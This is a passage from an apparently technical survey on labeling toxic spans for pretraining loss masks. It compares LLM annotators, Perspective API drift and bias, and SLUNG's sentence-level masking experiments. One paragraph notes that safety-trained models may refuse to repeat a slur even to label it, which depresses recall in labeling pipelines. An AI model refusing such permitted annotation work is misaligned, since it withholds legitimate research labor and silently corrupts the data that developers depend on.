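*LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) compared six models with human annotators on three tasks. Qualified crowd workers marked errors in short texts, such as weather forecasts and football reports, that were generated from data. Professional translators marked translation errors, and experts marked uses of 18 propaganda techniques in news articles. None of the tasks is toxicity detection, although the propaganda techniques include name-calling and emotionally loaded language.

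The models gave a reason for each span, quoted it and chose a category. The table shows the range of F1 scores against the human spans:

| Task | Category must match | Category ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in texts generated from data | 0.18–0.33 | 0.35–0.46 |
| Translation errors | 0.16–0.26 | 0.26–0.37 |
| Propaganda techniques | 0.05–0.14 | 0.17–0.34 |

These scores look poor, but people don't agree closely on such tasks either. Kasner and colleagues also used gamma, a measure of agreement on both the position and the category of spans that corrects for chance and has a maximum of 1. On texts generated from data, the strongest models mostly matched the agreement between two crowd workers. On propaganda, the experts' gamma was 0.31 before they discussed their differences, and the highest model score was 0.20, for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. (The paper's text instead gives the best model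 score as 0.16, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.)

Low agreement with a human reference doesn't show which side is wrong, so the researchers judged some of the annotations themselves. They checked 216 spans from models, without knowing which model had produced them, and 108 from crowd workers:

| Verdict | Models, texts from data | Crowd workers, texts from data | Models, propaganda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 52 | 49 | 55 |
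| Partially correct | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Wrong category | 13 | 17 | 14 |
| Incorrect | 26 | 31 | 31 |
| Undecidable | 3 | 7 | 2 |

On the texts generated from data, the models made about as many errors as the crowd workers. Ignoring wrong categories, which wouldn't matter for a loss mask that treats all harm alike, 73% of the models' spans and 65% of the crowd workers' were at least partly right. The model sample had equal numbers of spans from each model and category, so these figures aren't the precision a developer would see in practice. They also don't measure recall, because the researchers checked only spans that a crowd worker or model had marked.

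The model spans that the researchers judged correct had 24% overlap with the human spans, or 51% ignoring category. People and models apparently found different errors, and a detector's measured precision would be too low if the human reference missed many real errors.

Some models also marked far too many texts. Translators found no error in 66% of the translations, whereas GPT-4o left only 7% unmarked and Llama 3.3 only 6%. Gemini came closest to the translators, leaving 50% unmarked. If a model behaved this way with toxicity, it would flag words in most harmless documents, and harmless documents make up most of a pretraining corpus.

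The prompt had a large effect. Without detailed guidelines, Llama 3.3's F1 on a development set fell from 0.20 to 0.11. Asking it to reason step by step lowered the score to 0.09, because the model then dismissed many real errors and marked 0.8 spans per text instead of 2.4. Five worked examples helped Llama but hurt DeepSeek-R1. Kasner and colleagues therefore recommend detailed guidelines over examples.

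Models are much cheaper than crowd workers. Annotating 1,000 texts cost about $500 with crowd workers, $10.50 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and $3.60 with o3-mini. The texts averaged 118 words, so at o3-mini's rate, annotating a billion words would cost about $30,000. A trillion words, which is not unusual for pretraining, would cost about $30 million.

### Toxic and hateful spans

Atil and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on toxicity. They tested models on the toxic examples among TRuST's 982 test texts. They prompted each model to copy the comment with the toxic words in brackets, or to answer "all sentence" if the whole comment was toxic.

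| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpanBERT, trained on human spans | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o, step-by-step reasoning | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Llama 70B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 0.45 | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, step-by-step reasoning | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, step-by-step reasoning | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
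| o4-mini | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, step-by-step reasoning | 0.68 | 0.16 | 0.26 |

The models made different kinds of errors. If their spans were used as loss masks, almost half of the words GPT-4o masked would be harmless, while Llama 70B would leave more than three quarters of the toxic words unmasked. Neither size nor reasoning had a consistent effect. The 8B Llama beat the 70B version with the basic prompt but did much worse with step-by-step reasoning. Adding one or two similar examples to the prompt improved the Llama models and Claude, but no prompted model outperformed SpanBERT.

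SpanBERT learned from the same annotators whose marks served as the reference, so its advantage over the prompted models doesn't necessarily reflect better judgment. It could pick up the annotators' habits, such as when to mark a whole sentence, while the prompted models had only short instructions. Those models are also at least a year old, and Atil and colleagues didn't try elaborate prompts, so the results may underestimate what a developer could achieve now.

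The test covered only toxic comments, so it didn't measure how often the models flag words in harmless ones, and avoiding those errors is a hard part of the job. About 35% of the test spans were whole sentences, and most prompted models did much better on those than on spans within a sentence, as did SpanBERT.

Results in other languages look better. In the Chinese test described earlier, Qwen3-8B and Gemini 2.5 Pro both had an overlap F1 of about 80. For Persian hate speech, *From Triage to Impact* (2026) reports the overlap between the words that people and a model selected as evidence:

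| Evidence for | Between people | Between people and the model |
|---|---|---|
| Who the target is | 73.2% | 86.5% |
| Which hateful tactic the post uses | 80.3% | 84.3% |
| The moral judgment | 76.1% | 81.9% |

These numbers don't show that models handle Chinese or Persian better than English, because the datasets, instructions and metrics all differ. For example, the Persian instructions specified the shortest span that directly supports the label, which leaves less room for disagreement about length.

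Refusals could distort all such results, because a model trained to avoid offensive language may decline to repeat a slur, even to label it. Atil and colleagues don't report a refusal rate, so some of the low recall in their table could come from refusals. If a labeling pipeline treats any answer it can't parse, including a refusal, as "no spans", it would give the most offensive texts the same loss weights as harmless ones. A developer should count refusals separately and send the refused texts to another model or a person.

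### A prompt that always returns a span

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CANS*, use span labels to make a model less toxic without retraining it. Their method strengthens or weakens individual neurons. To decide how much to change each one, it measures how the change would affect

$$-\frac{1}{|A|} \sum_{t \in A} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $A$ is the set of tokens in the toxic span. Raising this quantity makes the span less probable. Each token counts for $1/|A|$, so a one-word span puts the full weight on that word, while a ten-token span gives each token a tenth.

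For the toxicity data, a model wrote 25 continuations for each prompt. A document classifier labeled a continuation toxic if its score was at least 0.5, and Wu and colleagues kept 500 toxic ones. GPT-5.6-sol then had to find a span in each. Its instructions were roughly as follows:

- Accept the classifier's label, even if you disagree with it.
- If the label is "toxic", choose an expression connected with the toxic content, plus any nearby words it needs to keep its meaning.
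- If you can't isolate a toxic expression, choose a meaningful fragment and record it as "contextual". Quotations, medical terms and literal uses of a word are all acceptable.
- Return exactly one unbroken, exact quote with its character offsets. If the quote occurs more than once, use the first occurrence.

The prompt requires GPT-5.6-sol to return a toxic span for every non-empty continuation, even if nothing in it is toxic. Suppose the continuation is "the vet examined the bitch and her puppies" and the classifier scores it at 0.6. Even if GPT-5.6-sol correctly interprets the sentence as being about a dog, it still has to return a span, probably "bitch". The classifier's error then becomes a token label that looks as if a second model had confirmed it.

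A sentence like "Go back where you came from" causes a different problem. The classifier may correctly label it toxic, but no part of it is toxic by itself. The model might return "Go back", "where you came from" or the whole sentence, and the choice would be mostly arbitrary. The *CANS* prompt records such spans as contextual, so a developer could leave them out. The formula above, however, gives them the same weight as any other span.

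The first-occurrence rule would pick the wrong "idiot" in the comment about Dostoevsky. The limit of one span also leaves any second insult unmarked.

These errors may not matter much for the purpose *CANS* describes. The method averages over 500 examples, so arbitrary choices can partly cancel out. With Qwen3-4B, the share of prompts that led to toxic text fell from 19.2% to 1.0%, with no loss in average capability. However, Wu and colleagues don't compare these spans with human ones or with whole responses, so the result doesn't show how accurate the spans need to be. They list the dependence on span annotations as a limitation. The same prompt would be a poor choice for a loss mask on ordinary text, because every false alarm by the document classifier would produce at least one wrongly masked word.

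### Labeling a sample and training a classifier

Because of the cost, a developer would normally have the large model label only a sample, then train a small token classifier on those labels to score the rest. Rathi and Radford train theirs on coarse labels from Claude. The small classifier processes each text once and outputs a score for every token, so scoring the full corpus also avoids the problems with offsets and quotes.

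The small classifier can be more accurate than its labels if the large model's errors are random. Suppose the large model flags "idiot" in 80% of the insults that contain it and misses the rest at random. A classifier trained on these labels would learn to give the word a score of about 0.8 in such insults, and with a threshold of 0.5 it would flag all of them.

A small classifier trained on a large model's labels can amplify the large model's systematic errors. If the large model wrongly flags "refugees" in 60% of the hostile posts that mention them, the small classifier could learn to flag the word in every such post. The small classifier may also fail to learn some of the labels. In *Text2Grad*, the smaller model found fewer than half of the tokens that GPT-4o had labeled as poor.

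One check is to run the large model several times and keep the spans on which the runs agree. This works if the runs make independent errors. When each of five runs has a 20% chance of mislabeling a word, a majority vote is wrong only about 6% of the time. But if the model consistently mislabels the word, the runs agree and the vote is still wrong. In the translation results from Semin and colleagues, F1 typically varied by only about half a point between runs but was around 10, so stable scores didn't indicate accuracy. The individual spans may have varied more than the averages did.

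Using several models doesn't fully solve this. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) reports that models rating replies to hate speech agreed more with one another than with human experts. None of the 144 combinations of model, prompt and rating dimension exceeded "fair" agreement with the experts. The models rated whole replies rather than marking spans, but models could share misconceptions about toxic words too.

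Having people approve the model's spans is also a weak check, even when the reviewers agree with each other, because they may accept plausible spans that they wouldn't have chosen themselves. In *Learning to Explain* (2026), two people reviewed words that a model had selected as reasons for a label. Their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.84 for movie-review sentiment and 0.64 for grammar. The paper contrasts these figures with 0.46 for HateXplain, but that figure measures agreement on the labels of whole posts, not on the highlighted words.

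The case for model labels is still strong when crowd workers make as many mistakes and cost more than a hundred times as much. A developer can use the savings to have trained people mark a random sample before they see the model's labels. The sample should include harmless texts, because forced spans and models that flag too much do the most damage there. It doesn't have to be large to estimate precision. If the true precision is 70%, an estimate from 300 independently chosen flagged spans would usually be within about five percentage points. Measuring recall would take more work, because people would have to read many unflagged texts to find the harmful words that the model missed.

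## Perspective API and disagreement among toxicity classifiers

Perspective API, a free service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017, became the standard tool for researchers who needed to score large amounts of text for toxicity. Jigsaw will close it at the end of 2026. Researchers have run the same texts through different versions of Perspective and through competing classifiers, so there is good evidence on how much a toxicity score depends on the tool that produced it.

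### What Perspective returned

Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that would probably make someone leave a discussion. A developer submitted a comment and received a toxicity score from 0 to 1, and could also request scores for insult, threat, profanity and other attributes. Google's 2020 specification of the service also describes span scores, each with a start and an end position. These resemble per-token scores, but the spans typically covered whole sentences.

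Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, reviewed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. Eighteen were critiques, and the reviewers sorted the other 223 by use:

| Use | Papers |
|---|---|
| Evaluating Perspective itself, usually as a baseline | 83 |
| Judging the outputs of language models, or finding prompts that provoke toxic ones | 61 |
| Measuring toxicity in online discussions | 50 |
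| Filtering pretraining data | 29 |

Researchers also used the scores as training labels for new classifiers. Perspective's errors passed directly into the results, except in studies that evaluated Perspective itself.

According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective API will run until December 31, 2026, but Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access in February. As of October 2026, only existing users can get scores. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets so that later researchers can use them for comparison.

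### What a score of 0.9 means

Researchers disagree about how to read Perspective scores. *aiXamine* (2025) takes a score of 0.7 to mean that seven in ten human moderators would consider the text toxic. *How Toxic Can You Get?* (2025) treats the score as a confidence level because Jigsaw calibrated it with isotonic regression, a method that adjusts raw scores to match the share of toxic texts in a reference set. Hartmann and colleagues consider the scores uncalibrated because Jigsaw normalized them on a set with equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic texts.

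A score can be accurate on an evenly split reference set and still be much too high for ordinary text. Let $s$ be the probability of toxicity in the balanced set and $\pi$ the share of toxic texts in a developer's corpus. If the two collections differ only in that share, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{toxic}) = \frac{s\pi}{s\pi + (1 - s)(1 - \pi)}.$$

A text that scores 0.9 has a 0.32 probability of being toxic if one text in 20 is toxic, and a 0.08 probability if one in a hundred is. In the second case, a developer who set the loss weight to $1 - s$, where $s$ is the score, would train on texts that score 0.9 at a tenth of the normal weight, although 92% of them are harmless.

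The right cutoff therefore depends on the corpus. The cutoff must be above $1 - \pi$ for a text at the cutoff to be more likely toxic than non-toxic, and $1 - \pi$ is 0.95 in the first corpus and 0.99 in the second. Hartmann and colleagues found that researchers instead chose a cutoff, such as 0.7, for each study and often didn't report it.

Perspective also scored each text without its context, according to Hartmann and colleagues, although Google's specification has a field for the article or parent comment. "They should all be shot" could be a threat in a thread about refugees or a filming plan in a thread about movie scenes, but it would get the same score in both. They also cite a finding that Perspective read only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit missing from the published documentation. If so, the score for a 2,000-word article would reflect roughly its first 80 words.

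Words that identify a group raised Perspective's toxicity scores. In Jigsaw's own early tests, "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. Later studies found that Perspective flagged African-American English and reclaimed slurs too often. It also gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and its English equivalent 0.97. Jigsaw published little about its annotators, so outside researchers could measure these differences but not explain them.

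*Lost in Moderation* (2025) used SHAP to examine several commercial moderation services, including Perspective, and found that the services relied too much on identity terms. They also missed hateful posts that only implied an insult, and some that contained positive words such as "brave" or "respect". A loss mask based on such scores would tend to remove neutral sentences about a group and keep politely worded attacks on it.

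Perspective's faults are unusually well documented, partly because Jigsaw published its own bias tests and some of its data. Hartmann and colleagues warn against concluding from this that Perspective was worse than competitors that outsiders cannot inspect.

### How the scores drifted

Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time, didn't announce every update, and gave users no way to request an earlier version. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of these updates on RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used test of whether language models continue prompts with toxic text. Its creators had used Perspective to select about 100,000 sentences from web pages, about 25,000 from each quarter of the toxicity scale, and had then split each sentence into a prompt and a continuation.

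Pozzobon and colleagues scored the same sentences again in February 2023, more than two years after the original scoring:

| Toxicity of the whole sentence | Original scores | February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | about 25,000 | 48,600 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | about 25,000 | 25,796 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | about 25,000 | 19,719 |
| 0.75 to 1 | about 25,000 | 5,228 |

About 10,000 prompts moved from toxic (a score above 0.5) to non-toxic, and only 232 moved the other way. Pozzobon and colleagues report a 49% net fall in toxic prompts, although the counts in their table, 21,744 before and 11,676 after, give 46%. The fall could be smaller in ordinary text, because this dataset has only about 3.6 non-toxic prompts for each toxic one, so relatively few could move from non-toxic to toxic.

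Many of the largest changes look like corrections. The score for a prompt about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and the score for one that begins "Arthropods are invertebrate animals" fell from 0.84 to 0.11. The words "black", "white" and "sex" were common in the prompts reclassified as non-toxic. The largest increases were mostly for prompts with slurs or inventive swear words, such as one about "consummate bullshitters" whose score rose from 0.10 to 0.78. The newer version was probably more accurate on these prompts, but its scores weren't comparable with the old ones.

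The change affected published rankings. The HELM benchmark had tested 37 language models on RealToxicityPrompts and kept each model's original scores. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same outputs in April 2023, about six months after HELM's release, the share of toxic outputs changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th place to 23rd (a lower number means less toxic). The least toxic models were hardly affected.

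Two benchmarks could get different results from Perspective even on the same day, because RealToxicityPrompts uses the score for the whole text, whereas HELM used the score for the first span. Researchers also often combined new scores for a model's outputs with old scores for the prompts. This made models look less toxic than they did when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored both, presumably because the "toxic" group still included prompts like the one about the football club.

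Drift affects some comparisons more than others. Pozzobon and colleagues also rescored text from several detoxification methods, including UDDIA, which had been published only a few months earlier. UDDIA's highest toxicity score for each prompt, averaged over prompts, fell from 33.2% to 23.6%, yet it looked worse relative to the other methods than before. The relative positions of GeDi and DExperts barely changed.

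### Different classifiers on the same texts

Switching to a different classifier can matter more than updating the same one. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) compares Perspective with Meta's safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, on a public OpenAI test set. *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026) compares seven detectors on posts from Reddit and the Chinese social network Weibo about otome games, which are romance games aimed mainly at women. The table includes four of the seven detectors.

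| Texts | Classifier | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's test set | Perspective | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| | Llama Guard 3 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Weibo posts | Perspective | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| | OpenAI's moderation service | 0.41 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| | COLD, a detector for Chinese | 0.81 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| | DeepSeek-V3 (prompted) | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Reddit posts | Perspective | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
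| | OpenAI's moderation service | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| | COLD | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | DeepSeek-V3 (prompted) | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

Perspective and Llama Guard have the same F1 on OpenAI's test set but would produce very different loss masks. If 300 of 1,000 texts were harmful, then at their rates on that test set, Perspective would flag 165 of the harmful texts and 36 harmless ones, and Llama Guard would flag 243 harmful and 191 harmless. COLD correctly flagged none of the toxic Reddit posts, yet its accuracy on Reddit was 0.95 because toxic posts were rare.

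Some of the disagreement comes from differing definitions of harm. Llama Guard's F1 rose to 0.68 when its prompt described the test set's categories in detail, and to 0.70 with examples added. *Digital Guardians* (2025) tests GPT-4, Perspective and OpenAI's service on German newspaper comments, and warns that differing definitions of hate speech limit its comparison.

*Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation* (Gugg, Niederländer et al., 2026) ran four benchmark classifiers on the same language model outputs. Cohen's kappa was below 0.20 for most pairs. One of the four detects refusals and another detects compliance with harmful requests, so their low agreement with the toxicity classifiers is unsurprising. But Perspective and a classifier for implicit hate speech, which measure more similar things, reached a kappa of only 0.33 on the outputs for RealToxicityPrompts.

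Different classifiers can also make the same mistake on one kind of text. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) compared seven language models and 14 classifier settings with crowd labels on up to 1.25 million news comments. Among comments that the crowd considered non-toxic, Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12% of those without the word "you" and 51% of those with four or more second-person words. A single crowd rater flagged 6% and 10% of the same two groups. Haiku labeled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". All seven language models had this bias to some degree. A loss mask based on their labels would remove too much harmless text that addresses the reader, as chatbot replies usually have to.

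Agreement scores didn't reveal the bias. When Yue and Vance made each model flag as many comments as the crowd had, Haiku agreed with the crowd better than Google's Gemma 3 did (kappa was 0.31 against 0.26). But Haiku's labels showed toxicity rising with each level of replies, because deeper replies use "you" more often, while Gemma's labels and the crowd's showed it falling slightly. A developer who chose the labeler with the higher kappa would have chosen Haiku, whose errors were more concentrated in replies.

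### An audit of a pretraining classifier

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, checked a classifier on the kind of text that developers use for pretraining. SafeLM rates whole documents from 0 (safe) to 5 (severe). Minder and colleagues ran it on a large web corpus, treated scores of 3 or more as harmful, and had Claude Opus 4.6 rate samples of the flagged documents again:

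| SafeLM score | Share of all documents | Claude's score was lower |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.7% | 85% |
| 4 | 1.0% | 98% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 97% |

The cutoff for counting a document as harmful is 3, so any lower score clears a document that scored 3, but one that scored 4 might drop only to 3 and still count as harmful. Claude rated 61% of the documents that scored 5 as 0 or 1. Counting only these and the downgraded 3s, Claude would have cleared at least about 60% of the flagged documents, if the samples were representative. Typical false positives included website registration records, source code and chemical safety data sheets.

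The audit covered only flagged documents, so it can't measure how much harmful text SafeLM missed. It also relied on a single model's judgment, and an overly lenient model would have produced similar numbers.

Minder and colleagues accepted the low precision because a false flag did little damage. They added a short passage about values to each flagged document and still trained on the original text. For comparison, they trained a filtered model with a loss weight of 0 on every token of the flagged documents, which made up 5.5% of its training tokens. If Claude's ratings are right, most of those documents were harmless, so the model's results are weak evidence of what a more precise filter could achieve.

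### How a changed score reaches the tokens

When a score applies to a whole sentence, changing the score affects every token in it. In RealToxicityPrompts, masking sentences that scored 0.5 or higher would have removed about half of the sentences under the original scores and a quarter under the 2023 scores. For the prompt about the football club, a weight of $1 - s$ would have risen from 0.13 to 0.99 for every token. If the API were updated while a developer was scoring a corpus over several weeks, the developer could apply two different standards in one training run.

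Token scores computed by attribution can change even when the comment's score doesn't. In the logistic classifier described earlier, "stupid" and "idiot" each have a weight of 6, and erasing either from "You stupid idiot" lowers the score by 0.047. Suppose retraining changes the weights to 2 and 10. The comment still scores 0.9999, but erasing "idiot" now lowers the score by 0.73 and erasing "stupid" lowers it by only 0.0008. A developer who monitored only comment scores would not notice the change.

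### Using one tool for training and grading

Some developers use Perspective both to filter a model's training data and to grade the finished model. Hartmann and colleagues object that the grading then treats Perspective's filtering errors as correct. In a simpler case, *aiXamine* tests models with prompts based on sentences that Perspective identified as toxic, and also uses Perspective to grade the completions.

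Suppose Perspective flags 5% of a model's outputs. Three of the five percentage points are toxic, and two are harmless mentions of some group. It misses another 2% of outputs, which contain implied insults. The developer retrains the model with a loss mask based on Perspective, and both kinds of flagged output fall by 80%:

| Share of outputs | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by Perspective | 5% | 1% |
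| Truly toxic | 5% | 2.6% |
| Harmless mentions of the group | 2% | 0.4% |

Perspective would show an 80% improvement, while true toxicity fell by 48%. The measured improvement would include the loss of harmless mentions. It would still reflect a real fall in toxicity, but the developer couldn't tell how large that fall was.

Grading with a second classifier helps only if its errors differ from those of the first. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative to Perspective, was trained on data that Jigsaw released for public competitions, so it probably shares some of Perspective's mistakes. Human ratings are a better check, although raters who see only the outputs could miss that the model has stopped mentioning a group. The developer also needs to test whether the model can still write harmless text about the groups and topics that the classifier tends to flag.

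### Frozen and updated classifiers

A developer can avoid drift by downloading a classifier such as Detoxify and never changing it. Anyone with the same weights can then reproduce the scores. Hosted tools are less predictable. OpenAI offers its moderation model under a name that always points to the latest version, and prompted language models can give different answers to the same question. When Yue and Vance had Haiku relabel the same comments, 2.4% of its flags changed.

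A frozen classifier keeps its mistakes and doesn't learn new language. A frozen copy of the 2020 version of Perspective would still score the Indonesian football club as toxic. *Lost in Moderation* includes hateful posts that moderation services missed because the posts used unfamiliar terms for their target, and new terms will keep appearing. Freezing also preserves any bias the classifier already had. According to its documentation, Detoxify tends to score profanity as toxic whatever the author's intent.

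A developer who uses the scores as loss weights can store them with the corpus, which keeps the training data reproducible after a service closes. But grading a new model requires scoring new text, which nobody will be able to do with Perspective after 2026. Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or calibrated open classifiers reported alongside them, and would use the archived Perspective scores only for historical comparison.

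The best compromise is to use one frozen version throughout a training run and its evaluation, and consider updates only between runs. Pozzobon and colleagues suggest that benchmarks keep a fixed set of texts and rescore it whenever they add a model. A developer could also rescore a fixed set before adopting a new version of the classifier, and have people label the sentences on which the old and new versions disagree. Those labels would show whether the update corrected mistakes, as with the football club, or introduced new ones.

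## Sentence-level toxicity scores as loss labels in SLUNG

Wang and colleagues tested SLUNG by using an existing toxicity classifier's scores to determine the loss during pretraining. The classifier scores whole sentences, and each token gets its sentence's score. If "You stupid idiot, the Danube flows into the Black Sea" scores too high, the loss changes for "Danube" as well as "idiot". With a full stop after "idiot", the statement about the Danube would get its own score and would probably remain a training target. Reddit users often leave out punctuation, so the labels depend partly on how people punctuate.

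SLUNG is meant to train a model that can recognize toxic text without producing it. A masked insult stays in the model's context, so it can help the model predict "rude" if the next sentence is "Sorry, that was rude". A masked toxic sentence at the end of a document teaches the model almost nothing, because no text follows it.

### The classifier and its thresholds

In *Dolma*, Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) describe two classifiers they trained to filter a three-trillion-token corpus of the same name. Both use FastText, which averages vectors for the words in a text and applies a linear classifier to the result. This is fast enough for a huge corpus but takes little account of word order. Both were trained on Jigsaw's labeled comments, which, according to Yue and Vance, come from Wikipedia's talk pages.

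The "hate" classifier treats comments tagged as insults, threats or otherwise toxic as positive examples, but not those tagged only as obscene. The "NSFW" classifier treats obscene comments as positive and all others, including threats, as negative. "This recipe is fucking great" might therefore score low on the first and high on the second. Wang and colleagues don't say which score they used, or whether they combined the two.

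They sorted the sentences of their Reddit documents into three groups:

| Group | Score | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Not toxic | below 0.0001 | 97 million |
| Possibly toxic | 0.0001 to 0.99 | 81 million |
| Definitely toxic | above 0.99 | 34 million |

The lower threshold is very strict. If the scores were calibrated probabilities, only one in a thousand sentences that scored 0.001 would be toxic, yet all of them would count as possibly toxic.

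This group might contain a lot of harmless text, judging from Soldaini and colleagues' experiments. A cutoff of 0.4 removed 5.5–7.3% of their web text, while a cutoff of 0.0004 removed 29.1–34.9%. It's unlikely that nearly a third of web text is toxic, so most of what the stricter filter removed was probably harmless. Wang and colleagues' lower threshold is a quarter of that stricter cutoff. Still, in Soldaini and colleagues' tests, models trained on the more strictly filtered text generally did better on standard benchmarks, perhaps because the filter also removed a lot of poor writing.

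A score above 0.99 doesn't guarantee that a sentence is toxic. *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024) describes tests of other ready-made classifiers on old public-domain texts. One harmless passage scored 0.99, apparently because of the phrase "fear, hate and strike" and the word "army". Bible passages also scored high, possibly because of their archaic language. Dolma's classifiers may make different mistakes, but they were also trained on one kind of text and used on another.

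### Five versions of one training run

Wang and colleagues started from a late checkpoint of OLMo 1B, an open one-billion-parameter model trained on Dolma. They finished the original training run, which took another 1,020 steps and about 4 billion tokens. They replaced about 5% of the text in those steps with 212 million tokens from Reddit documents, dated March to December 2023, that had failed Dolma's toxicity filter.

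The SLUNG paper uses OLMo because its training data had already been filtered for toxicity, so any change in how the model handles toxic text should come from the new documents. Pretraining from scratch would have been a stronger test, but it was too expensive.

The table shows how each version treated the three groups of sentences. The last column gives perplexity on unseen, non-toxic Reddit text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better.

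| Version | Not toxic | Possibly toxic | Definitely toxic | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control (original OLMo) | absent | absent | absent | 18.78 |
| Low-risk baseline | ordinary loss | absent | absent | 17.19 |
| Toxic baseline | ordinary loss | ordinary loss | ordinary loss | 17.41 |
| Masked SLUNG | ordinary loss | masked | masked | 17.14 |
| Unlikelihood SLUNG | ordinary loss | ordinary loss | unlikelihood loss | 17.91 |

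The low-risk baseline uses only the harmless sentences from the Reddit documents, which helps separate the effect of toxic text from that of Reddit's general style. Wang and colleagues trained each version except the control three times, with different documents and a different data order each time.

The mask covers 54% of the Reddit tokens, and the unlikelihood loss covers only 16%. Wang and colleagues also tried unlikelihood on the possibly toxic sentences. This slightly degraded the model, a result they had expected because unlikelihood is more sensitive to false positives.

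Masking a wide set of sentences but penalizing a narrow one makes sense in practice, but it complicates the comparison between the two methods. The unlikelihood version trains normally on 81 million tokens that the masked version skips, including sentences that score 0.98. If one version turns out less toxic, the reason could be either the loss or the choice of sentences. A version that masked only the definitely toxic sentences would separate these two effects.

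### The cost on harmless text

The toxic baseline and the unlikelihood version differ only in how they treat the 34 million definitely toxic tokens, less than 1% of the training text. Switching those tokens from ordinary loss to unlikelihood raised perplexity on harmless Reddit text from 17.41 to 17.91. Wang and colleagues suggest that the penalty moved the model away from Reddit's style in general, even where the content is harmless.

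Sentence-level labels probably contributed to this. Most words in a toxic sentence, such as "you", "are" and "and", are also common in harmless ones, so the loss would penalize many ordinary words even if the sentence classifier were perfectly accurate. The unlikelihood version still predicted Reddit text better than the control, but its improvement was about half that of the masked version.

The masked version had the lowest perplexity, 17.14, but the difference from the low-risk baseline's 17.19 is within the margin of error. Comparing the two can't show whether wrongly masking harmless sentences hurts the model, because the low-risk baseline leaves out the same sentences, so neither version learns to write them. The perplexity scores may also understate the damage. If Wang and colleagues used the same classifier to select non-toxic test documents, the harmless sentences it wrongly flags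 would be missing from the test too.

All four retrained versions had a perplexity of 10.82 or 10.83 on unseen text from Dolma. This is reassuring about general ability, but the Reddit documents made up so little of the training data that a large difference was unlikely anyway.

### Writing and recognizing toxic text

Wang and colleagues measured how much toxic text the models produced by having each one continue 2,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and scoring the results with Perspective. Each model always generated the most probable next token, so it produced only one continuation per prompt. This method could miss a model that is almost as likely to write an insult as a polite reply.

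To measure recognition, they kept the language model fixed and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on its internal vectors. They used 8,000 comments from Civil Comments for training, half of them toxic, and another 2,000 for testing. They scored the probe by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one.

Wang and colleagues plot these results without listing the values, but the ordering is clear:

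- **Toxic output.** The control was the least toxic, and the toxic baseline was significantly more toxic than every other version.
- **Recognition.** The control did worst, and harmless Reddit sentences alone didn't improve on it. Both SLUNG versions did better than the toxic baseline.

The toxic baseline was worse at recognizing toxicity, which is surprising because it processed all of the same documents. One possible reason is that its internal vectors at toxic words must help predict more toxic words. In the masked version, those vectors are trained only to help predict harmless text, which may make it more useful for them to record that something toxic came before. Unlikelihood loss also gives the model direct information about the classifier's labels, because the model has to distinguish sentences it should imitate from sentences it should avoid. Wang and colleagues didn't test either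 explanation.

A linear probe shows that a model contains information about toxicity, but not whether the model uses it, so a model could have a high AUROC and still respond badly to an abusive user. Wang and colleagues checked whether the advantage persisted after instruction tuning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to follow requests, by training each version on 150,000 examples. Recognition improved in every version, and the SLUNG versions still had the best combinations of high recognition and low toxicity.

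The toxicity scores may make SLUNG look somewhat better than it is, because the classifier that set the loss and the one that graded the output both reflect Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024) reports that another classifier trained on Jigsaw's comments correlated at 0.8 with Perspective on 50,000 web documents. Dolma's classifier is smaller, so its correlation with Perspective could be lower. The probe is a more independent test, because people labeled the comments.

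### Adding more toxic text

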